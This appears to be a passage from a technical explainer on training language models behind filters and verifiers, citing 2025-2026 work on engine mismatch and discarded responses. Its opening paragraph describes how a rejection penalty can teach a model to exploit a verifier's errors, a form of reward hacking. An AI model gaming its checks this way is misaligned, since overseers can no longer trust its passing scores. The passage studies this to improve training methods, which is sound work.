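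A trainer could also penalize the model for each rejection. Redraws are far more common after B, so the penalty favours A. But it also rewards the model for passing the check when the verifier is mistaken, so the model can learn to exploit the verifier's errors.

A filter can also leave a model's preference for forbidden tokens unchanged. If the trainer uses the filtered probabilities, the log-probability of a permitted token $v$ is

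$$z_v - \log \sum_{u\ \text{permitted}} e^{z_u}$$

The logits of forbidden tokens don't appear in this expression, so training doesn't directly raise or lower them. They can still change, because all the logits depend on the same weights. A model trained behind a filter therefore may not have learned to avoid what the filter blocks.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The closest evidence from language models comes from experiments on differences between the inference and training engines. No supervisor rejects text in these experiments, so they test the theory only indirectly. However, one of Langlois and Everitt's examples of a modified action is a policy compressed to save computation, and inference engines often run a compressed copy of the model.

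Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, point out that an update can improve the model in the training engine but make it worse in the inference engine used for deployment. Suppose accuracy rises from 60% to 63% in the training engine but falls from 59% to 58% in the inference engine. A trainer who checks only the training engine will keep the update. Their method estimates whether the gap between the engines has become unfavourable and, if so, restores the previous version of the model. With compressed inference, it had the best average performance of the methods they compared on two small Qwen3 models. In Langlois and Everitt's terms, Liang and colleagues judge an update by the empirical policy instead of the virtual one, although they don't draw this comparison.

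*QaRL* (2026) describes another common correction, which multiplies each update by the ratio of the training engine's probability to the inference engine's. For a hard filter, the corresponding ratio is $\pi(v \mid s)$ divided by $\pi(v \mid s)/Z$, which equals $Z$ for every permitted token. The third training rule in the table above is therefore this correction applied to a supervisor.

The simplest response to an intervention is to leave the affected text out of training. Orseau and Armstrong warned that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce its own bias. As shown earlier, a prefix scorer trained only on good responses has the same problem because it gives A and B equal values.

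Recent training runs show that the choice of which responses to discard can matter a lot. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run that ignored every response cut off by the length limit. Many good responses were long, so the rule removed most of the data. Too few attempts at each problem remained for their rewards to differ, and learning stopped without warning in the training loss. Raising the length limit fixed the problem.

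*CARM* (2026) tested a rule that leaves out responses whose probabilities have changed too much since the model wrote them. When the rule applied to all responses, Qwen3.5-9B scored 75.63% on competition mathematics and 50.58% on a programming test. When it applied only to responses with below-average rewards, the scores were 60.28% and 42.22%.
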